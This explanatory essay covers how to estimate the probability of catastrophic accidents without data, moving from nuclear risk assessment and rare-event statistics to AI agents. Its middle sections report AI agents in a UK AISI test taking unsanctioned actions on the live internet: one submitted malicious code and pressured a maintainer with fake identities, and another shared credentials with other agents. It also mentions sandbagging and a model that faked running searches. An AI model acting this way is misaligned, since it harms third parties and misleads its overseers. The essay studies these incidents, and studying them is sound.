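# Judging the probability of catastrophic accidents when there are no data

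## What is being estimated when a catastrophe has never happened?

Risk assessment is the attempt to predict what could go wrong with an activity, how likely that is and how much harm it would cause. Assessors can count past house fires or car crashes, but the worst accident that a new or very safe technology could cause has often never happened. Regulators still have to decide whether to license the technology, and insurers still have to set a price for covering it. Assessors usually estimate how often accidents of any kind happen, which records may show, and then judge what share of them would be catastrophic.

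Much of the method comes from nuclear engineering. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces it to a framework that Farmer proposed in 1967. Farmer's framework assigned probabilities to a wide range of accidents instead of sorting them into "credible" and "incredible" ones. The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first comprehensive application to nuclear plants. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that such models generally deal with accidents so rare that nobody can check the results against accident statistics.

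*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives a definition of risk that the field still uses. Under this definition, analyzing a risk means answering three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The risk is the full set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. When a scenario has never occurred, the probability is the difficult part.

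### Terms and formula

An accident is an unintended event that causes harm, but an assessor has to decide exactly what that definition covers before counting accidents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) limits AI accidents to unintentional failures, which it separates from misuse, where people mean to do harm, and from misalignment, where an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, gives the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an example of a firm's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) imposing costs on other firms. An insurer that counts every harm the firm did not intend would include such an attack, while an assessor who follows *The AI Risk Spectrum* might call it misalignment and exclude it. The two would then report different accident frequencies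 for the same firm, even though they agreed on the facts.

Nuclear analysts have had the same trouble with more ordinary terms, such as "internal events". According to the NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, some include fires and floods inside the plant, some exclude them, and some use the term without defining it.

Exposure is the unit over which an assessor counts accidents, such as a flight, a reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), or a million agent tasks. The accident frequency is the expected number of accidents of any severity per unit of exposure. It is a rate, so it can be larger than one. It also applies to a particular system. For example, the definition in the NRC's *Core damage frequency* entry concerns damage to a reactor's fuel given that reactor's design and operation.

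A severity level is a class of harm with stated limits, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money. Without those limits, the label means little. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) counts errors by open-weight language models (models whose parameters anyone can download) per million queries at six severity thresholds. It reports about 3,000 "catastrophic" events per million queries for the models at the low end and about 53,000 to 63,000 for those at the high end. These counts are usable because the exposure and the thresholds are explicit. But a "catastrophic" event in the paper is an error that another language model scored at 3.0 or more for severity, so these are not counts of disasters.

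The remaining terms use conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. After an incident at a US reactor, as Siu and colleagues describe, NRC staff calculate the probability of core damage given that incident. A higher probability generally leads to a larger inspection team. A severity split is the set of conditional probabilities of each severity level, given that an accident has happened. These probabilities add up to one if the levels cover every accident and do not overlap. The catastrophic share is the conditional probability of the worst level.

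Gaps were a bigger problem for Kaplan and Garrick because they were listing scenarios. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had objected that any such list is finite and omits whatever nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category called "other", which gets a probability like the rest. A split by amount of harm already covers unimagined causes, but the person judging the probabilities may not have allowed for them.

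The rule that joins these quantities is elementary. The probability that two events both happen is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first, and Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, treats this as essential to every calculation of a scenario's chances. For accidents it gives:

**frequency of catastrophe = accident frequency × catastrophic share**

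In an example with invented figures, a firm's AI agents cause 2 accidents a year. A panel judges that 90% of accidents would be minor, with a loss of $10,000 each; 9% serious, at $1 million; 0.9% severe, at $100 million; and 0.1% catastrophic, at $100 billion. The frequency of catastrophe is then 2 × 0.001 = 0.002 a year, or one every 500 years on average.

Recent work on AI extends the same product to three factors. *R-BED* (2026) multiplies the probability of failure, the probability of harm given failure and the expected severity of that harm. It requires separate evidence for each: failure data from stated operating conditions, tests of what happens after a failure, and data on consequences. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies a failure rate, a prevalence and a severity, and notes that current safety benchmarks (standard test sets for models) supply only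 the failure rate. Counts can sometimes supply a missing factor. The same paper uses yearly figures to estimate that roughly 2 in 1,000 alleged copyright infringements escalate to litigation or liability. There are no records of AI catastrophes from which to make a similar estimate, but an assessor can divide the catastrophic share into smaller steps with an event tree, a diagram that traces an initial failure through later ones.

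### Probability of what, and over how much exposure?

Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows how much this definition leaves unspecified. Its first example is a forecast of a 40% chance of rain, which may mean that rain fell at some point on 40% of similar past days, that rain will fall for about 40% of the day, or that it will fall over about 40% of the area. A dry day is more likely than a wet one under the first reading, but some rain is almost certain under the other two.

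Harm from an AI system has the same ambiguity. Gasiola and colleagues observe that the chance of any one interaction causing harm is usually low, while the chance that some interaction causes harm during the year accumulates across all users and days. If the invented firm's agents carry out 20 million tasks a year, its 0.002 catastrophes a year come to one in 10 billion per task. If 1,000 firms ran agents like these, the same judgement would imply two $100 billion accidents a year. A panel that felt comfortable with "0.1% of accidents" might well refuse to endorse that estimate.

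The expected number of catastrophes is the sum of each firm's expected number, whether or not the firms' accidents are related, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year depends on how they are related. If 1,000 firms each have about a 0.2% chance a year and their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is about 86%. If every catastrophe came from a fault that struck all 1,000 firms at once, the chance would be only about 0.2%, but there would be 1,000 catastrophes together. Shared faults are a realistic worry. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) describes a newly discovered exploit that spreads through the tools that AI systems connect to and raises losses for the whole population of users.

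Exposure also limits what a test can show. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may respond safely throughout a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They estimate the probability that each query produces a given unwanted behaviour, and find that the highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. Their forecasts hold for up to a thousand times more queries than they tested. This is an advance for behaviour that testers can define and look for, but estimating the probability of a $100 billion loss also requires the probability that the behaviour, if it occurs, leads to such a loss, which has to come from another source.

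The EU AI Act leaves much of the risk assessment to the firms that provide and use AI systems. According to Gasiola and colleagues, the European Commission has presented no specific method of calculation. They warn of "risk hacking", in which a firm picks whichever interpretation suits it, and recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. That would help, provided firms also state the event and the exposure behind each estimate. *Definition of Risk*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, gives the engineering convention of stating probability per unit of time, so risk is measured in euros per year. This convention fixes the exposure, but the assessor still has to choose the event.

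### Chance, ignorance and judgement

A figure such as 0.1% reflects two kinds of uncertainty, which Paté-Cornell explains with a die. If the die is fair, each face has a probability of 1/6 and the next throw is a matter of chance, which risk analysts call aleatory uncertainty. If the die may be loaded, the probabilities themselves are unknown, which they call epistemic uncertainty. The invented firm faces both. The panel does not know what share of accidents are catastrophic, which might be one in a thousand or one in a million, and even if it knew the share exactly, it could not say which accident would be the disaster. More evidence can narrow only the uncertainty about the share.

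Kaplan and Garrick thought people had argued over the word "probability" for two centuries largely because it was used for two different ideas. They used "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. They then used frequencies to calibrate the probability scale. Giving an event, such as a horse winning a race, a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing 632 or lower, blindfolded, from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. An event that has never happened can therefore have a probability. Kaplan and Garrick told people who complained of having too few data to use probability that it was the only thing they could use in that situation.

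Risk analysts never quite settled on a vocabulary. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalls that a committee of the Society for Risk Analysis worked for four years on a definition of "risk" and gave up. For an event that could in principle recur, he preferred a curve of probabilities over its possible frequencies, one of several alternatives to a single number.

A counted probability is the number of events divided by the exposure. A judged probability is set by a person or panel without such a count. Even a counted probability requires some judgment, because somebody has to decide which past cases to include. Siu and colleagues point out that pooling accidents from many reactors assumes the plants are "exchangeable", meaning identical in design and operating under the same conditions. They reject this assumption because risk depends heavily on the details of each plant and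 because the industry has made major safety improvements over the years.

When a catastrophe has never happened, the estimate of its probability depends heavily on the method. Gasiola and colleagues write that a frequentist, who takes probability to be the rate of past occurrence, may estimate zero, while a Bayesian starts from a prior (a probability held before seeing the data) and arrives at an estimate above zero. They add that the frequentist reading would reward a firm for collecting as little data as possible.

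Kaplan held that a judged probability need not be mere opinion. Following E. T. Jaynes, he argued that two people with exactly the same knowledge must reach the same probability, because Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given evidence, determines it. Real panels fall short of this ideal because their members do not have exactly the same knowledge. When the evidence is an absence of events, much of the answer also depends on the prior each member started with.

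There is very little evidence on AI catastrophes. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* finds too few historical losses to fit a model of how such losses cluster, and offers analogy with events such as cloud outages as the only alternative. Pinter needed values for an economic model in which AI agents raise the chance of an economy-wide loss, and asked frontier language models for plausible ones, calling the exercise exploratory. These values are also judgments, though they came from language models instead of human experts.

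### Where the expected loss comes from

The expected loss is the average loss over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the invented firm, the calculation is as follows.

| Severity level | Share of accidents | Loss per accident | Accidents per year | Contribution to expected loss per accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 90% | $10,000 | 1.8 | $9,000 |
| Serious | 9% | $1 million | 0.18 | $90,000 |
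| Severe | 0.9% | $100 million | 0.018 | $900,000 |
| Catastrophic | 0.1% | $100 billion | 0.002 | $100 million |
| All | 100% | | 2 | about $101 million |

About 99% of the $101 million comes from the catastrophic share. If the panel had put that share at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the total would fall to about $11 million. Doubling the minor losses would add only $9,000. The firm can check the accident frequency and the cost of minor accidents against its own books within a few years, but it has no observations of the catastrophic share, on which the result almost entirely depends.

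Real losses could follow the same pattern as the invented figures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large events dominate the expected loss, if little effort goes into controlling extreme risks. Insurers would then have to hold far more capital. With a heavy enough tail, selling more policies would stop helping, because each new policy would add exposure to catastrophe faster than it added premium.

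The average is also an odd description of this firm's position, because nine accidents in ten cost it $10,000 and no level of accident costs $101 million. Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as probability times consequence because this equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, and they wanted to consider the whole curve of losses. Paté-Cornell adds that the average is insufficient for a decision maker who gives extra weight to extremes. Gasiola and colleagues describe the opposite hazard, a blind spot in which an extreme harm passes as minimal risk if its probability is low enough. If the panel put the catastrophic share at one in a billion, the $100 billion accident would contribute $100 to the expected loss, and the total would drop to about $1 million. The firm would be slow to discover such an error from its own accidents, because even if the true share is one in a thousand,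 at two accidents a year the average wait for the first catastrophe is 500 years.

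## What can a record without catastrophes show?

A record in which no accident was catastrophic still limits how common catastrophes can be. Suppose each of n trials has the same probability p of producing some event, and the trials are independent. The probability that no trial produces it is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the value of p at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

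**(1 − p)^n = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so np is about 3 and the limit is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

In a severity split, each accident is a trial and a catastrophic outcome is the event. If none of 50 recorded accidents was catastrophic, the 95% upper limit on the catastrophic share is about 3/50, or 6%. Lowering that limit to 0.1%, the invented panel's estimate, would take about 3,000 accidents without a catastrophe. A firm with two accidents a year would need 1,500 years to record that many. A thousand such firms could do it in 18 months, provided their accidents were similar enough to pool.

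The limit means that if the true share were above 6%, a record with no catastrophes would rarely occur. It does not mean that the share has a 95% chance of being below 6%. If the true share were 10%, the chance of 50 accidents without a catastrophe would be about 0.5%. It would be 61% for a share of 1%, 95% for 0.1% and almost 100% for one in a million. Fifty accidents without a catastrophe are therefore good evidence against a share of 10%, but they hardly help an assessor choose between 0.1% and one in a million.

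### How the prior decides the answer

An assessor who wants an estimate as well as a limit needs a prior. The assessor can conveniently write it as a set of imaginary accidents, spread over the severity levels, and add these to the real ones. The estimated catastrophic share is then the fraction of all accidents, real and imaginary, that are catastrophic.

An assessor who uses a uniform prior over four severity levels in effect adds one imaginary accident to each level. After 50 real accidents with no catastrophe, the estimated probability that an accident is catastrophic is 1/54, or about 1.9%. Another assessor might centre the prior on 0.1% and give it the weight of 10 accidents, which adds 0.01 of an imaginary catastrophe. The estimate is then 0.01/60, or about 0.017%. The first estimate is about 111 times the second, although both use the same record.

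| Prior | Before any accidents | After 50, none catastrophic | After 3,000, none catastrophic | After 50, one catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over four levels | 25% | 1.9% | 0.033% | 3.7% |
| Centred on 0.1%, weight of 10 accidents | 0.1% | 0.017% | 0.00033% | 1.7% |
| Centred on 0.1%, weight of 1,000 accidents | 0.1% | 0.095% | 0.025% | 0.19% |

As accidents without a catastrophe accumulate, the first two assessors' estimates both fall, but after 3,000 accidents they still differ by a factor of 100. A single catastrophe among the first 50 accidents would have brought them within about a factor of two.

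How far a clean record lowers an estimate depends on the prior's weight as well as its average. The 50 accidents are poor evidence about shares near 0.1%, but they cut the second assessor's estimate to a sixth because the prior was worth only 10 accidents. A prior that weak allows a small chance that the share is several per cent or more, and that small chance accounts for most of the 0.1% average. The clean record makes those high shares less plausible, so the average falls. An assessor with good reasons for 0.1% would give the prior more weight, and 50 accidents would then change the estimate very little.

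### Limits of reliability testing

The same arithmetic applies to software that controls aircraft and reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. If the system just met that target, a tester running one copy would wait an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies would cut the wait to 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than 10. By the rule of three, demonstrating the target with 95% confidence would take about 30 billion hours of operation without a failure.

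Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which use the improvement from each bug fix to predict how reliable a program will become. They used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one, fixing successive bugs had cut the chance of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

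They allowed one exception. If a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run it much faster than real time, the test may be feasible. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the million years of testing would take 1.3 years. Language models have some of this advantage because testers can put millions of queries to them quickly, but the consequences of an answer don't unfold any faster.

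Littlewood and Strigini observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that the requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art, and that developers do not usually demonstrate rigorously that their software meets them. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, called the levels of reliability that can be claimed with scientific justification "relatively modest".

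The problem arose again with driverless cars. In 2016 RAND, a US research institute, calculated how far they would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) classes RAND's result as a classical confidence statement, like the rule of three. For example, the rule would require about 300 million miles without a death to support a claim of at most one death per 100 million miles.

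The 2020 paper addresses this with conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, and few experts can honestly provide one. The conservative method needs only a partial description of the prior. It then uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among all those that fit the description. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argued in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that certainty about a safety claim is rarely possible, so expert judgement is bound to remain part of the case.

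Suppose a panel says only that it is 90% confident that at most 0.1% of accidents are catastrophic. The least favourable prior puts 90% probability on a share of exactly 0.1%, and the other 10% on whichever share raises the estimate most. Before any accidents, that share is 100%, and the estimate is about 10%. After 50 accidents without a catastrophe, it is about 2%, and the estimate drops to about 0.18%. If the panel had been only 50% confident, the estimate after the same 50 accidents would be about 0.65%.

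This improves on the rule of three, which gave 6% for the same record, but the improvement comes from the panel's 90%, which somebody still has to justify. However long the clean record, the estimate can't fall below 0.1%, because the panel didn't commit to any lower figure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes versions of the method that go lower by starting with some confidence that the software has no faults, which a long clean record then strengthens. That starting confidence may be reasonable for a short program that engineers can inspect line by line, but it is hard to see what would justify it for an AI agent with access to the internet.

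### A measured frequency with an unknown severity split

AI agents can misbehave often enough for the rate to be measured in a few days. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents built on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

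Ten runs in 122 is 8%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 4% to 15%, which is quite informative for four days of testing. Nine of the 10 runs came from the 43 in which AISI tested Mythos 5, and one came from the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had none in a combined 44 runs.

The same tests barely limit what share of accidents could be catastrophic. AISI found no real-world harm from the 19 actions, so a strict definition of an accident might exclude all of them, leaving no accidents from which to estimate that share. If an assessor counts all 19 as accidents and treats them as independent, the equation behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 15%. Counting each of the 10 runs once raises the limit to 26%.

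Even the 26% figure depends on treating the cases as more independent than they were. AISI writes that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and arose mainly from one agent's sustained activity. Later agents found and reused accounts an earlier one had left behind. One agent also deliberately published its own account credentials so that others running the same test could use them, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. If an assessor treats the whole sequence as one event, the 95% upper limit on the catastrophic share is also 95%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to dependent runs by adding a second unknown, the chance that a run fails when the previous one has failed.

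The 8% figure comes from unusual conditions. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity and given the agents access to the internet. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It is just as hard to generalise from the absence of harm, because AISI shut down every run within an hour of the alert, and in several cases it thought the margin between failure and success was narrow.

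More tests would narrow the estimate of how often attacks occur. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the evaluation in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 frequently attacked, even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. But nobody in a simulation can lose money or be hurt, so more runs would not add any observations of how much harm an attack would do.

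### Forecasting outputs too rare to observe

When a behaviour is too rare to appear in a test, researchers can sometimes extrapolate from queries that came close to producing it. Jones and colleagues, working at Anthropic, converted each query's probability p of producing the behaviour to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores follow a straight line:

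**ln(1/n) = aψ + b**

Here 1/n is the fraction of queries that score above ψ. The researchers fitted a and b to the ten highest test scores and extended the line. With 1,000 test queries, they could observe the scores that mark off the top 1% and the top 0.1%. They used the line to predict the score that marks off the top 0.001%, which is roughly the score of the worst query to expect among 100,000.

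In forecasts about instructions for making dangerous substances, the prediction for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The share was 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the first figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method fits a line through ten points, so the result depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of query as the testers did, but an adversary has good reason to send different ones.

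Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of a harmful answer in any wording. They altered a model's internal activity so that it often gave harmful answers, sampled its answers, and weighted each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's parameters, and another language model decides which answers count as harmful.

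Their results show how misleading a small test can be. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when asked each one once. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each query, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer. Wording also mattered. For one query to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion, and a paraphrase raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. An assessor who tested only the first wording would have underestimated the risk by a factor of 300 million. Angell and colleagues found that estimates from 30% of their paraphrased queries predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well, but both groups were paraphrases of the same questions.

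Other researchers reach rare outputs in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, find prompts that produce fairly extreme responses, search near them for more extreme ones, and multiply the conditional probabilities from each stage. They needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's internals. But their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn against treating the results as rates in deployment. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where plain sampling is infeasible, and proposes a way to score estimates of them.

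*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used at OpenAI that relies on real traffic instead. The researchers took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the unreleased model write a new one. The resulting rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. This method is more direct than extrapolation, but it cannot measure failures as rare. The researchers note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would be unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing at least one is about 10%, and if none appeared, the rule of three would still allow a rate 30 times the true one.

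All of these methods estimate how often a model produces a certain kind of output. None of them measures the harm that follows. Even "severity", where the term appears, describes the output. Eshra and colleagues measure it by the length of the response or the amount of repetition. A dangerous answer would have the same probability under the model whether it went to a curious student or to someone with a laboratory, who could do more harm with it.

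A good estimate of how often a model gives harmful answers could still help in judging their severity if someone traced what happened after each one. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 query in 10,000 and handles a million queries a day produces 3,000 harmful answers in a month. If investigators traced all of them and found no catastrophe, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.1% on the share of harmful answers that lead to catastrophe. None of these research teams traced what users did with an answer.

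### Why a record ages

Every calculation so far treats the trials as alike, but developers replace their models every few months. Williams and colleagues studied four deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, about one every two months. At that pace, the thousand firms that needed 18 months to collect 3,000 accidents would use about nine models in that time, and most of the record would come from models they no longer used.

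How useful an old record is depends on what has changed since. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with the assumption that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common in GPT-5.4 as in the previous model. The simulation did better for 11 of 20 kinds but was no more accurate overall. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it did better for eight. The old rate is therefore a fair guide to behaviour that stays the same, but an assessor does not know in advance which behaviour that will be. The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, so earlier records could not have contained it, and the forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21.

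AISI admits to a similar mistake in its own tests. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement as capabilities advanced. The severity split can also change separately from accident frequency. A better model may cause fewer accidents while a larger share of them are catastrophic, for instance because users trust it with more important work.

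An assessor can discount old evidence instead of discarding it. If each of the 50 accidents under an earlier model counts as half an accident, the record shrinks to 25 and the limit on the catastrophic share rises from 6% to 12%. Choosing one half is another judgement. Researchers on driverless cars have developed a more formal approach, summarized in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They count safe operation before a software change as evidence for the new version, assuming the change was an improvement. That assumption is in doubt for a new AI model with new abilities.

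The same paper describes staged deployment, in which a developer starts with little exposure and increases it as the current version builds up a record of safe operation. This limits harm while evidence is scarce. It suits failures that are common enough to appear in the early stages, but a version that lasts two months would need 3,000 accidents in that time, none catastrophic, to support the claim that at most 0.1% of accidents are catastrophic.

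## How is a probability built from steps that can be judged one at a time?

When there are too few accidents to estimate a catastrophe's probability directly, an assessor can break the catastrophe into steps. The whole sequence may never have happened, but some steps happen often enough to measure their frequency, and specialists may know enough about the others to judge how likely they are. Engineers draw the steps as a fault tree or an event tree.

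A fault tree traces a failure back to its causes. Bell Laboratories introduced the method in 1962 and Boeing later adopted it for aerospace, according to *JFTA-Bench* (2026), which tests language models on fault trees. The analyst puts the failure at the top and works down to basic events, usually faults in single components, joining the levels with gates. A failure passes up through an AND gate only if every event directly below the gate happens, and through an OR gate if at least one does.

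An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event, such as a reactor losing its coolant. It then branches at each safety system or operator action, depending on whether that safeguard works (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). Each path through the branches is one way the accident could develop. Nuclear analysts combine event trees with fault trees (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). A fault tree can supply the probability for one branch of an event tree.

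### A small event tree for AI agents

For the invented firm, the initiating event is an accident in which an agent does something harmful, such as corrupting a customer's records. The accident becomes a catastrophe if nobody stops the agent promptly, the harm spreads to other firms, and nobody reverses the harm in time. Suppose the panel gives each of these three steps a probability of 10%, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

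| How the accident ends | Calculation | Share of accidents | Severity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody stops the agent promptly | 90% | 90% | Minor |
| Nobody stops it, but the harm does not spread | 10% × 90% | 9% | Serious |
| The harm spreads, but somebody reverses it | 10% × 10% × 90% | 0.9% | Severe |
| Nobody reverses it in time | 10% × 10% × 10% | 0.1% | Catastrophic |

These are the same shares the panel judged directly in the earlier example, but each one now has reasons that somebody can check. The tree simplifies by giving each ending a single severity level. In practice, harm that spread before it was reversed might already have cost $100 billion.

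A fault tree can break down the first 10%. The agent carries on if the monitoring software misses the action and the human check also fails. The human check fails if nobody looks, or if somebody looks and wrongly approves. Suppose the software misses 25% of harmful actions, and staff don't look at 25% and wrongly approve 20% of the rest. The human check then fails 25% + 75% × 20% = 40% of the time, and both safeguards fail 25% × 40% = 10% of the time.

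Later steps in the tree have far fewer recorded accidents. In a firm with two accidents a year, an agent would carry on unchecked about once in five years, and the harm would spread about once in 50. A thousand such firms would together have about 60 accidents in three years in which the harm spread. If somebody reversed the harm in all 60, the rule of three would put an upper limit of about 5% on the chance of failing to reverse it, and so a limit of 1% × 5% = 0.05% on the catastrophic share of accidents. Applying the rule directly to the firms' 6,000 accidents, none of them catastrophic, gives the same limit. Dividing the accident record into steps therefore adds no information. The estimate improves only with evidence about a step from outside that record, such as 300 drills in which staff try to restore corrupted data.

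### When one failure makes the next more likely

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if the panel judges each step assuming that all the earlier failures have happened, but not if it judges each step in isolation. The 10% from the fault tree, for example, was calculated on the assumption that the software and the staff fail independently. If staff look only at actions that the software has flagged, they also miss everything the software misses, and the chance that both fail is 25%.

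A common cause is a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose that in 1% of accidents an outage at the firm's cloud provider has disabled its monitoring, its network controls and its backups, so all three steps go wrong. In the other 99% the steps are independent, and each goes wrong 9.1% of the time. Each step still goes wrong in 10% of all accidents, so the firm's statistics on any one safeguard would not change. But the share of accidents that become catastrophic rises to about 1.07% (1% + 99% × (9.1%)³), about 11 times the original figure. The firm should expect a catastrophe every 47 years instead of every 500.

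A panel that knew about the outages could still get the right answer by multiplying, because it would use different conditional probabilities. It would put the chance that nobody stops the agent at 10%, the chance that the harm then spreads at 18%, and the chance that nobody then reverses it at 59%. The last figure is so high because, once the harm has spread, an outage is more likely than not to be the reason, so the backups have probably gone too. If the panel knew only that each step goes wrong in 10% of accidents, it could conclude only that between zero and 10% of accidents become catastrophic.

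Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe two remedies in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. If the analyst can identify the common cause, they can add it to the model as a separate event on which the later steps depend. If not, they can link the steps with a copula, a mathematical function that leaves each step's own probability unchanged. Someone still has to judge the number that sets the strength of the link, and Murray and colleagues chose not to use a copula in their own models, for simplicity.

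Murray and colleagues also identify a common cause of error that would affect every model of this kind. If tests understate what an AI system can do, because the testers didn't try hard enough or the system deliberately underperformed, all the estimates based on those tests will be too low. They expect this possibility, once included, to influence the result more than any other parameter.

### Reactors and chemical plants

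*Severe Accident Risks* (1990), better known as NUREG-1150, was a successor to the NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study and used conditional probabilities to assess five US nuclear plants. For each plant, analysts first estimated how often the reactor core would be damaged. They then estimated how likely the containment, the structure meant to keep radioactive material in, was to fail if the core was damaged.

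Records of pumps, valves and generators helped with the first estimate, but there were few observations of how molten fuel, steam and burning hydrogen would behave inside a real containment. The NRC therefore set up panels of specialists to judge the questions that contributed most to the uncertainty. The specialists gave probability distributions, which the analysts averaged. A computer then ran the event trees many times with values drawn from the averaged distributions.

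The study estimated that faults inside the plant would damage the core about 40 times in a million reactor-years at Surry, a pressurized-water plant in Virginia, and about 4.5 times at Peach Bottom, a boiling-water plant in Pennsylvania. Its tables put the chance of containment failure after core damage at roughly 8% for Surry and 84% for Peach Bottom. Multiplying the two figures for each plant gives similar rates of containment failure, about 3 in a million reactor-years at Surry and 4 at Peach Bottom.

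The study estimated the average yearly chance that a person living near the plant would die soon after an accident at about 2 in 100 million for the pressurized-water plant and 5 in 100 billion for the boiling-water plant. The boiling-water plant's risk was 400 times lower, even though its containment was more likely to fail. The risk depends on how much radioactive material escapes and how long people have to leave, as well as on whether the containment holds.

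In 1990 the NRC's commissioners also approved 0.1 as a goal for the conditional probability of containment failure in new reactor designs, meaning that the containment should hold in at least nine out of ten core damage accidents. They did not make the figure a requirement in itself, and they said it should not discourage efforts to prevent accidents.

That caution was justified, because making a plant safer can raise its conditional probability of containment failure. Suppose a design suffers core damage 10 times in a million reactor-years and the containment fails in one of those cases. The conditional probability is 0.1, which exactly meets the goal. If engineers then prevent five of the nine accidents that the containment would have survived, core damage falls to 5 in a million reactor-years and the conditional probability doubles to 0.2. The plant now misses the goal, although nobody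 is at greater risk than before. Similarly, if a firm's AI agents stopped making small mistakes, a larger share of their remaining mistakes would be catastrophic.

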